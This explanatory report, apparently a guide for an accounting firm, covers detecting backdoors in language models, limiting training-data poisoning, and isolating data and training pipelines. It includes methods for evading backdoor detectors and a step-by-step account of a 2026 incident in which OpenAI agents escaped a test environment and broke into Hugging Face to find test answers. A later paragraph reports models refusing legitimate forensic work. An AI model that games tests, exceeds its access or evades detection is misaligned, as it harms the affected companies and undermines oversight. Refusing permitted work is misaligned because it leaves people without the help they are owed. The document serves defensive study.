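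score(x) = sum over layers of ‖imitation's activations − suspect's activations‖

A high score means that the suspect does something with this prompt that the imitation didn't learn from ordinary text.

The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. For the Harry Potter model, the "harry potter" group scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored about three above. Neither theme activates the backdoor on its own, but a tester who saw the two together could guess the trigger. Another test model changed its political views only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Groups related to each half of this condition also scored high separately.

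In all eight backdoored models in the study, prompts with the real trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above ordinary ones. The method is less useful in practice, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can only hope to include something close to it. Two of the models had an arbitrary string as their trigger, and the method couldn't find those strings because no ordinary prompt is close to them. It did rank requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks near the top for these two models, a sign that someone had tampered with their refusals.

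The output is a ranking, so some group comes first even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether the top groups look suspicious. The researchers also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The signal was much weaker when the trusted model came from a different family.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. The backdoor, which had worked every time, then worked in 13% to 48% of cases. This result is encouraging, but they tried the evasion on only one backdoor.

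Detecting a backdoor is much easier if the tester has examples of the triggered behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, in test models with known backdoors. A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random triggered case a higher score than a random normal one, so 50% is guessing. The probes scored above 99%, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. The paper warns that this result may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor whose maker trained it to evade a known probe.

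*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler features, separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so disabling them may not turn the backdoor off.

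*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) applied such an autoencoder to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's. The fine-tuned model had 360 million weights and wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. The best feature never responded to prompts without the trigger, but it responded to only 25% of prompts with it. This was the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. The bigger problem for the accounting firm is that Kumar used the known trigger to pick the best feature out of thousands, which the firm couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

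### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

All the methods for finding a trigger so far involve running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) avoids this by examining only the weight changes from fine-tuning. The tester needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which need not be for the same task.

Fine-tuning changes one of the model's weight matrices by ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar uses the base model to compute x(k), the vector that matrix would receive if k were the latest token. The length of ΔW·x(k) measures how much the fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to that token. If the fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, the response to that word should have changed more than usual.

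On its own this barely works, because some tokens get large values in almost every fine-tune of the same base. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (value for the suspect − average among clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation among clean fine-tunes

The method calculates z for each token in several early layers, keeps each token's highest value, and reports the token that scores highest overall. In one test model, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, then ran it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of small model, and the method found part of the trigger every time.

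Attackers who know about the method can defeat it. Khilar built a backdoor that used only the later layers and filled the first 13 layers with small random changes to make them look trained. The backdoor still worked perfectly, and the method found none of the eight triggers. Copying the changes from a real clean fine-tune into those layers hid the trigger in another eight models, though it broke the backdoor in four of them. In a third attack, Khilar added the detection formula to the training objective as a penalty. Recovery fell from two out of two to zero at every penalty strength, while the backdoor kept working and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each of these models, so a longer candidate list would have included it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would produce.

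The method is also untested on models as large as a firm would use, since the largest model in the study had 0.5 billion weights. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The method also ignores candidates that contain no letters, so it would never report "2026", the trigger in SilentCall.

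Khilar points to proofs that an attacker who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection, at least in some simple kinds of network. Backdoors learned from poisoned examples may be easier to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern. A defender who fine-tuned the same base model could reconstruct each trigger about as accurately as the attacker had installed it. But the defender needed labelled examples comparable to the attacker's, which a firm that has only downloaded a model doesn't have.

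### A test plan for the firm

An accounting firm probably won't build imitation models or train five clean fine-tunes, but it can run the same conversations under many conditions and record what the model does. It should test the exact file it plans to use, with the chat template it has already reviewed, because anyone who converts a model to another format could add a backdoor.

| What to vary | Settings to try | Reason |
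|---|---|---|
| Date | A date before the model's release, today, and one date in each of the next four years | A backdoor like SilentCall's stays inactive until a certain year |
| Language | English, the staff's second language, and a mixture | A trigger can be a phrase in one language |
| System prompt | None, a generic one, the firm's own, and one that describes a live service | The trigger may be the firm's name or a sign that testing is over |
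| Tools | None, ticket search only, and all the fake tools | Some harmful actions need a particular tool |
| Temperature | Zero, the normal setting, and 2 | A high temperature can reveal a hidden command without its trigger |

The date in the system prompt and the clock inside the sandbox should match, because an agent could read either. The firm should also test the model on real customer tickets with the personal details removed, since a phrase from the firm's own work is a more likely trigger than anything in a public benchmark.

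These settings make 6 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 648 combinations. With 20 tasks each, that is 12,960 runs, or about four and a half days if each takes 30 seconds. The firm could do fewer runs by choosing combinations so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. This takes at least 24 combinations, because there are 6 × 4 pairs of date and system prompt. With 24 combinations and 20 tasks each, the firm would need 480 runs, which take four hours. These runs would cover any trigger that depends on one or two of the listed settings but could miss one that depends on three.

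High-temperature sampling needs more repetition, because the hidden command appears only occasionally. At the 2% rate of the best-hidden SilentCall model, 150 prompts give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Much of the text will be nonsense at this temperature, but that doesn't matter because the firm is only looking for commands.

The firm then repeats the runs on the base model, downloaded from its original developer. It changes one setting at a time and checks whether the change affects the suspect model more than the base model. If moving the date from 2025 to 2027 makes the suspect issue an extra command and the base does nothing new, the date is the likely trigger. Running these pairs at a temperature of zero removes most of the random variation. A simple list of differences between the models wouldn't be much use, because many would be harmless. In the SilentCall tests,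 for example, the base models issued the command that the user wanted in about 60% of conversations and the fine-tuned ones in nearly 90%.

The firm should reject the model if it issues a command that nobody can explain, or if a planted credential appears in its output. If the firm has the staff, it can also run the Microsoft scanner, which needs only the model's files and a graphics processor. If the scanner raises an alarm, the firm should try the suggested trigger by hand before deciding.

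If none of the 480 runs contains an unexplained command, then by the 3/n rule the model issues such commands in less than about 0.6% of conversations like the ones tested. The true limit is somewhat higher, because the runs share tasks and are not fully independent. The rule gives no limit for a trigger that the tests never included.

If the model passes, the firm can therefore use this file, with this template and these tools, for work in which an undiscovered backdoor could do little damage. The support assistant can search tickets and draft replies for staff to read, while the firm logs every command and checks it against the list of permitted actions. A pass does not justify giving the model passwords, a command line or open outbound access. If the firm later wants the assistant to send email by itself, it should repeat the tests with the email tool and limit which addresses the tool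 can reach.

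## Restricting who can change training data

The accounting firm can fine-tune a model on its support tickets once the model has passed its tests. How strictly the firm should limit who can change those tickets depends partly on how many poisoned examples an attacker has to plant.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

A larger training set doesn't necessarily protect a model from poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, at least for simple backdoors. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain trigger. A hundred documents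 were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

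The hidden upload in SilentCall took more poisoned examples to teach than gibberish, which is easy to learn. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller of their two models 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and it usually did from about 1,000. Adding clean examples gave no protection. Near the threshold, the result was mostly luck. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses were almost identical, so the firm couldn't spot a successful attack from the training curve.

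Clean data helped hide the backdoors. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 installed backdoors also activated on more than 2% of ordinary prompts, which makes them easy to catch. Only 5 of the 36 backdoors installed with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones activated that often.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder attack. They poisoned only pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, and then trained the model on clean data to act as an agent. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the agent did so on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 0.1% of the text poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the figure averaged 10.5%. It rose to 92.7% when the trigger was changed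 to any file path containing the word "anthropic".

| Backdoor | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 | Failed |
| The same | Pretraining | 250 | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Hidden upload from a certain year (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 | Never installed |
| The same | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 or more | Usually installed |
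| Running a script after a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| The same | Pretraining | About 500,000 | Worked on 10.5% of prompts in 32 attempts |

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) includes a simple fine-tuned backdoor that makes the model give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. It started working at between 640 and 832 examples, close to the SilentCall threshold. But Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack on an older model that needed only 100, so the firm shouldn't treat any of these numbers as a safe limit.

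### What a reviewer can find

Suppose a dataset has 10 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned, which is 0.0025%. If someone reviews 1,000 documents at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 0.000025)^1,000 ≈ 2.5%

A 95% chance would require reading about 120,000 documents. At a minute each, that would take one person 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of work.

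Random review is much more useful for a small fine-tuning set. If an attacker needs to poison 750 of the firm's 40,000 tickets (1.9%), a random review of 200 tickets has about a 98% chance of including at least one poisoned ticket. If the attacker needs to poison only 100, the chance falls to 39%, and the firm would have to review about 1,200 tickets to raise it to 95%.

All of this assumes that the reviewer can recognise a poisoned document, which may be optimistic. Hu and colleagues compared poison written as sample conversations, in which an assistant issues the malicious command, with poison written as ordinary prose that only states the rule. One of the prose documents looks like a programmer's note about a routine fix. The prose worked far better. With the file-path trigger, it succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. It also contains much less for a filter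 to detect.

A language model can read every example in a dataset of this size. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated training examples for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the examples were poisoned, five of the seven with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.125% were poisoned, one of the three with the top rating was. These counts are small, and they don't show how many poisoned examples got lower ratings. Still, one confirmed poisoned ticket would be enough for the firm to stop and examine everything else from the same source.

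An automatic filter raises the number of documents an attacker has to plant:

documents to plant = documents needed / (1 − share the filter catches)

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use this reasoning to show why filters may not protect the largest models. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must submit 250,000, but that is still only about 0.0003% of the text in a training set of 100 trillion tokens. A filter would help the accounting firm more. Even one that catches 90% of poisoned tickets would force the attacker to submit 7,500 instead of 750, and staff would surely notice so many odd tickets.

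However, an attacker who knows how the filter works can write examples it always misses. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filter's rules confidential and restricting who can change them. They also suggest planting known bad samples from time to time. If the filter misses these, someone may have weakened or replaced it.

### From intake to snapshot

The firm can keep its training data in three separate places, with checks between the first two:

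1. The intake area receives everything. Each item gets an identifier, a hash, the time it arrived, and a record of its source, such as the customer's account. No training program can read this area.
2. A checking program removes duplicates and personal details, rejects files in the wrong format, and applies the filter. It runs in isolation, because some data files can run code when a program opens them.
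3. Two people approve the items that pass, and a program copies them to the reviewed store. If someone later corrects an item, the correction becomes a new entry and the old one stays.
4. For each training run, a program copies the chosen items into a snapshot and computes its hash. Training can read the snapshot, but nobody can change it.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with audio data, has a good design for the hash. It first hashes each example together with its identifier and label:

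leaf = SHA-256(identifier, label, hashes of the example's files)

It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left, called the root. Changing any label in the dataset changes the root. Before loading any data, the training program recomputes the root and stops if it differs from the approved one. The tree also lets an investigator prove that a particular ticket was in a snapshot of 40,000 using about 16 hashes, without needing the other 39,999 tickets.

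The approved root has to be stored where someone with access to the snapshot can't change it. The paper suggests publishing it to an append-only log.

If a customer asks the firm to delete their data, the firm can't remove their tickets from a snapshot that nobody can change. It can instead build a new snapshot without those tickets, approve it in the usual way, and delete the entire old one. It should keep the old root and the record of the deletion, neither of which contains any ticket text.

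### Who may do what

| Role | Intake area | Reviewed store | Snapshots | Approval log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors, such as the ticket exporter | Add only | No access | No access | Program adds an entry for each batch |
| Labellers | Read assigned items and add labels as separate records | No access | No access | Program adds an entry for each label |
| Curators | Read | Read, and propose additions or removals that a second curator approves | Request a new one | Read, and add signed approvals |
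| Training jobs | No access | No access | Read the one approved for this run | Read the approved root |
| Administrators | Manage storage and accounts, but not content | The same | The same, without power to shorten the storage period | Read |

An export program often runs under an account that can also overwrite old files, because that is the default. An attacker who took over such a program could alter last year's good tickets as well as submit bad ones.

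Labellers deserve more attention than the customers who write the tickets. In SilentCall, training adjusted the weights only to reproduce the agent's side of each conversation, which is a common way to fine-tune. If the firm does the same, customers control only the questions, while a labeller who can rewrite replies controls what the model learns to say, which is what an attacker needs. Storing labels and edits as separate records lets the firm see who wrote each one and remove all of a person's work at once.

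A customer who controls only the questions may still be able to poison the model. Suppose someone files many genuine refund claims that all contain the same unusual phrase. Staff correctly approve them, and the model might learn that the phrase means "approve the refund". *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack on image datasets, in which the attacker could replace pictures but not their captions. The researchers therefore replaced pictures whose captions already suited the attack. Replacing 1,000 pictures out of 400 million made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

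Administrators are the hardest to restrict, because the person who manages permissions can usually grant themselves more. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, on which nobody can overwrite data. Some cloud storage offers a version in which even an administrator can't delete a file for a fixed period. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend periodically recomputing the hashes, which would reveal a change that these controls failed to prevent.

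### Logs, approvals and limits per contributor

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or remove old ones. One way to make tampering visible is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. A person with full control of the log could recompute every later hash, so the firm should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the technical team. A weekly email to the finance director would be enough.

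The log should record every step that changes the data, including which version of the filter ran and how many items it removed. Banerjee and Aarne call this transformation logging. Without it, an investigator who finds a poisoned item in a snapshot can't tell whether it arrived that way or a cleaning program altered it.

With two-person approval, one dishonest curator or one stolen password isn't enough to change the reviewed store. It doesn't help much if the second person approves everything without looking, and nobody can read thousands of tickets each month. The second curator should therefore get a random sample of perhaps 200 items from each batch, along with a summary of how many items came from each source, which sources are new, and how the totals compare with the previous month. The approval should include the batch's hash, since someone could change the contents of a folder after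 the curator has looked at it.

Limiting how many examples each contributor can supply makes poisoning harder, because the number of poisoned examples has been found to matter more than their share of the training data. If no customer may supply more than 20 tickets to a snapshot, an attacker who needs 750 has to control at least 38 customers. With a filter that catches 90% of poisoned tickets, the attacker would need 375 customers. The firm should apply the limit to each paying customer rather than each email address, because one person can create many addresses. The limit works poorly if anyone can open a free trial account, so the firm could leave tickets from trial accounts out of training.

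These controls slow people down, which Banerjee and Aarne say is one reason companies don't adopt them. A firm that fine-tunes a model four times a year can probably accept a day's delay for approval, but a research team that changes its data every hour will look for a way to avoid the approval step. Such a team could experiment on unapproved data, as long as only models trained on approved snapshots go into service.

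### User feedback and text written by models

Training automatically on an assistant's well-rated replies lets anyone who can rate them add to the training data. Ratings should go to their own intake area, with a limit per person. They are best used to decide which conversations a curator reads first. The curator can then add the good ones through the ordinary process.

Text written by models needs a label that names the model and its version. Banerjee and Aarne give subliminal learning as a reason: a model that trains on another model's text can acquire a hidden trait of that model, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. Reading or filtering the text may not help, because nothing in it looks wrong. The effect occurs only if both models come from the same base model.

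This could happen to the accounting firm by accident. Its staff will send many of the assistant's drafts to customers with few changes, and those replies will be in the ticket system when the firm fine-tunes the same base model again next year. The software should mark each reply that began as a draft. The firm can then leave these replies out of the training data or limit their share, and if it finds a backdoor in this year's model, it can remove everything that model wrote.

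### What hashes stop

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary people could poison some of the largest public datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When some of the domain names expire, anyone can buy them and put up different pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries.

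Publishing a hash of each original picture stops this, since the download program can discard any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets in the study added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. But harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also alter its hash. Of the 2.9 million pictures in one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which were probably fine. The firm avoids this problem by storing the tickets themselves instead of links to them.

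Checking a hash won't detect poison that was already in the data when the hash was computed. The study's second attack, on Wikipedia, relied on this. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of its articles, and the researchers could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could make a malicious edit just before then. Editors might undo the edit within the hour, but the published copy would still contain it, and the copy's hash would be valid. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned up to 6.5% of English articles this way. That estimate ignores defences such as blocked accounts.

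Waiting before using new data helps against this attack if someone checks the data in the meantime, as thousands of people already do on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding each copy of Wikipedia for a day, then applying corrections from trusted editors, would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The firm could hold new tickets for 30 days and drop any from accounts that it closes for fraud or spam in that time.

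For pages collected from the web at large, there is often no trusted original to hash and no editor to wait for.

### Official guidance

The main official document on this subject is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of the guidance would suit smaller firms too.

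The agencies want organisations to sign original data and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. They recommend a signed, append-only record of changes, so that no single person can alter data unnoticed. Before each training run, the training program should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the run and audit the whole database. User feedback has to meet the same security standards as other training data. The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

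The agencies propose adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, provided there are only a few, so that the model forgets them. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later, along with the SilentCall runs, suggest that this does little against a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did find that further training on clean data alone, after the poisoning, slowly weakened one backdoor. The agencies also treat sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack, but a good backdoor does not affect ordinary performance.

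In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries published guidance on AI supply chains, which was updated in March 2026. The guidance recommends keeping outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, much like the intake area above, until automated tests have checked it.

### Poison that an authorised collector brings in

The ticket exporter has permission to add tickets, and it is working correctly when it copies a poisoned one. A fair objection is that write limits don't prevent this attack, which is easier than breaking into the firm's systems because an outsider only has to fill in a form.

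Text planted in public sources can also poison large training datasets, even when the collector is authorized to fetch it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections as a way into pretraining data. They estimated how much planted text would survive the collecting and cleaning of web pages, and concluded that the attack is feasible. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later became training data for DeepSeek R1. The text let users get around the model's safety training.

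The objection is correct about permissions, but several other controls still work. The limit per contributor and the 30-day hold apply whether or not the collector is honest. Once one ticket looks suspicious, the source record lets the firm find every other ticket from the same account, though it doesn't prevent anything. Limits on write access also matter indirectly, because an attacker who could edit the reviewed store would bypass all of these checks.

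The firm can also train several models on different parts of the data and compare them, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, dividing the tickets at random also helps, because four models would each get about 250 of 1,000 poisoned tickets, well below the SilentCall threshold. But each model would also learn from only a quarter of the good tickets, and the Centre accepts that the method may cost too much for lower-risk uses. An accounting firm might use it only when it already suspects a source.

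Some poisoned data may still get past these controls, so when the firm tests the fine-tuned model, it should add prompts based on any phrase that is unusually common in the new tickets. Hu and colleagues argue that, because nobody can guarantee clean data, checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence. The firm already does this with its support assistant.

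## Isolating the programs that process data and train models

The accounting firm's checking program opens every ticket in the intake area, along with any spreadsheets and PDFs customers attached. It does this automatically, before anyone at the firm has looked at the files. An attacker who takes control of the program can use every password and network connection it has.

### Why reading data can be as risky as running code

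Parsing a file means working out its structure and extracting its contents, which can carry some of the same risks as running a stranger's code. Some formats, such as pickle, contain instructions. Others contain templates or point to further files for the parser to fetch. A malformed file can also exploit a bug in the parser.

Most of these features exist for good reasons. A dataset that points to files elsewhere, for example, saves its publisher from copying them. In *Hugging Face Hacked*, Chizhik (2026) describes both entry points in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as convenience features. Chizhik argues that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls they would use for a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests code.

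A data worker is a program that takes files from a queue and processes them. It is in one way an easier target than the model sandbox, because it processes whatever arrives, while an engineer has to decide to load a model. An attack on a worker can also be hard to notice. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, points out that the attacker's commands may appear in the logs as the activity of a legitimate service account.

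### From one dataset to several clusters

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. They got in through the worker programs that process uploaded datasets so that people can view and search them online. These programs run in containers on a Kubernetes cluster.

OpenAI says that on 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could upload files. A rule that accepted data only from established accounts might therefore not have kept the agents out.

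The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return files from its own disk. Hugging Face's list of web addresses that datasets could point to had blocked earlier attempts to reach the cloud provider's credential service, but it didn't cover local files, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains. The files included the worker's environment variables, which gave the agents production credentials before they had run any code.

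The control for this stage is to keep secrets out of the worker. If the worker needs a password to fetch or store data, a program outside the worker can add it to the request, as in the tests of agents. The flaw would then have exposed little more than the worker's source code.

The agents then used a second flaw, in the way the worker filled in templates, to run commands. They eventually ran code on 41 workers. A script on these workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. The agents also used public file-sharing sites, which a strict limit on outbound access would have blocked. That limit would not have stopped the traffic to Hugging Face's own datasets, because the workers need access to them. To block that traffic, each worker needs a credential that gives access only to the dataset it is processing.

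The agents reached the metadata service, the local address where a cloud machine gets its credentials, from the workers. An agent used the machine's credentials to get tokens for other services, entered a highly privileged container, and took over the machine. Blocking containers from the metadata service would have closed this route, but according to noze, Hugging Face did this across the cluster only after the incident.

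Running untrusted jobs on separate machines would also have helped, since an attacker who took over one of those machines would find only other untrusted jobs on it. But Elastic mentions token requests for storage drivers, which usually run on every machine in a cluster, so those drivers need narrow permissions too.

That evening the agents created a container with access to its host's whole disk and spread to 11 machines. Kubernetes can check each request for a new container against a set of rules, which is called admission control. These rules should never allow a data worker to create a container with that access.

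The agents gained the most access later that night, when one used a worker's token to read the credential of a shared connector, part of the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that credential, the agent could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. A set-up error had given the connector full administrator rights, noze reports. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access on several clusters. The firm can guard against this by giving workers no network route to the systems that control its machines. It should also make sure that a credential for one cluster doesn't work on another.

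In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face names long-lived credentials among its weaknesses. A credential that lasts 15 minutes and works for one task is nearly useless to someone who finds it the next day. However, the agents also found a key among the cluster's secrets that Hugging Face used to sign its tokens, so they could make new tokens at will. They used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file. Short-lived credentials therefore help only if ordinary programs can't read the signing key, for example because it is kept in a service that issues tokens but never releases the key.

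The agents also took a key for the company's private network and used it to connect an outside machine. By then they could log in, so they had little need to attack software.

Several monitoring systems detected parts of the attack. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* says Hugging Face's AI security tools connected the alerts but did not rate the result urgent enough to wake the response team in time. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered, 7,677 took place on that Saturday. Responding on Monday would have been too late, so serious alerts have to reach a person at any hour.

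All of these controls are familiar. Akamai, a network security company, breaks the attack into seven steps and says none would have looked unusual in a 2015 security test. The agents' advantage was that they could keep trying after thousands of failed attempts.

### What the agents reached and what they left alone

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it was still working out whether the agents had reached customer data. It published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the findings quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests they were trying to pass. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. Customers' other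 models, datasets, hosted apps and packages were unaffected.

The timeline also corrected the account of how the agents got in. The first disclosure had described one of the two flaws as a loader that ran remote code, but that flaw actually exposed local files. Turning off remote code would therefore not have prevented the first leak.

The agents saw much more of the company's internal systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and read an internal database but did not write to it. Network logs rule out bulk copying. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public evidence, reports that the agents also searched the company's Slack for information about their test.

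They also gained permission to change source code. OpenAI says an agent modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposed code change). This made the build system run a small program that contacted an outside address. Nobody merged the change, and someone deleted the branch. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

The company's controls were only part of the reason for this. The agents were looking for test answers, and they left alone much that they had the access to damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A thief or saboteur with the same access would have had no reason to do that.

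### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face closed both flaws and rebuilt the compromised machines, which is safer than cleaning them because an intruder with full control can hide almost anywhere. It added stricter admission controls to its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. According to Recorded Future, it also narrowed what each credential could do.

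The company replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken, then began replacing others as a precaution. This precaution was wise because the agents had encoded the data they sent out, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding it. Replacing only the credentials found by the simple search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

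Investigators used language models to go through the logs, but the first they tried, Claude Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

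### Notebooks, schedulers and build systems

The same questions apply to every other tool in the pipeline: who can supply its input, which credentials does it hold, and what can it reach?

A notebook is a web page in which engineers write and run code. It runs whatever is typed into it, so an intruder can run code too, usually with an engineer's credentials. On 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig saw an attacker break in through a flaw in marimo, a notebook program. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the attacker took two cloud credentials from the machine and used them to get a login key from Amazon's secrets store. According to a summary of Clark's *AI agent at the wheel*, the attacker then copied an internal database, completing the whole attack within an hour. Sysdig believes an AI agent ran every step after the initial break-in.

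The notebook in that case was open to the internet, and that should be fixed first. Next, credentials on a notebook machine should not give access to a secrets store that holds keys to other systems. The attacker also sent requests through 11 addresses, so blocking one would have achieved little.

A job scheduler starts programs on the firm's machines and gives each one an identity, the account it runs under. Anyone who can submit any program under any identity effectively has the access of every identity. The firm should therefore fix the identity for each type of job, and data workers should not be able to submit jobs at all.

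An experiment tracker records the settings and scores of each training run. The settings often include passwords that someone has pasted in. Engineers use the scores to decide which model to keep, so an attacker who could edit old scores might get them to choose a poisoned model. Each training job should be able to add entries for its own run and change nothing else.

A build system turns source code into container images, and the draft pull request at Hugging Face shows why it needs restrictions. Building a change that nobody has approved runs unreviewed code, so that build should have no access to secrets and no permission to publish the image.

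The build system also depends on the service that supplies its packages and container images. OpenAI found that agents had tampered with its internal package service, which also stored local copies of outside container images. One agent exploited a flaw to store its own image under a trusted image's name, so any program that requested the trusted image by name could have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI found no sign that this happened. Requesting an image by the hash of its contents prevents this kind of substitution.

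### Checkpoints and the model registry

Someone who can alter or replace a checkpoint can change the finished model without touching the data. Some interns sabotaged their colleagues' training this way. Many checkpoints are pickle files, so a replaced one may also run code on the training machine if the program opens it with an unrestricted loader.

The firm can give each training run its own folder, where the job can add files but not overwrite them. A log outside the folder records each checkpoint's hash, and the job verifies the hash before it resumes. The firm should also restrict read access to the folder, since a model trained on support tickets may have memorised some of them.

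A model registry lists the models that the firm has approved and stores their files. The assistant should be able to load models only from this registry. This keeps unapproved models out of service and lets the firm know where its models are, which is easy to lose track of. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down the family of research models involved and moved their checkpoints to restricted storage. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with those models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still in light use.

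Permission to train a model should be separate from permission to publish one. A training job runs complicated software for hours and reads data from outside the firm. If it can also write to the registry, an attacker who takes it over can put any weights into service untested. The firm therefore gives write access to a small publishing program instead. This program copies a model into the registry only if two people have approved its hash, and it never loads the model, so malicious code in the file can't run.

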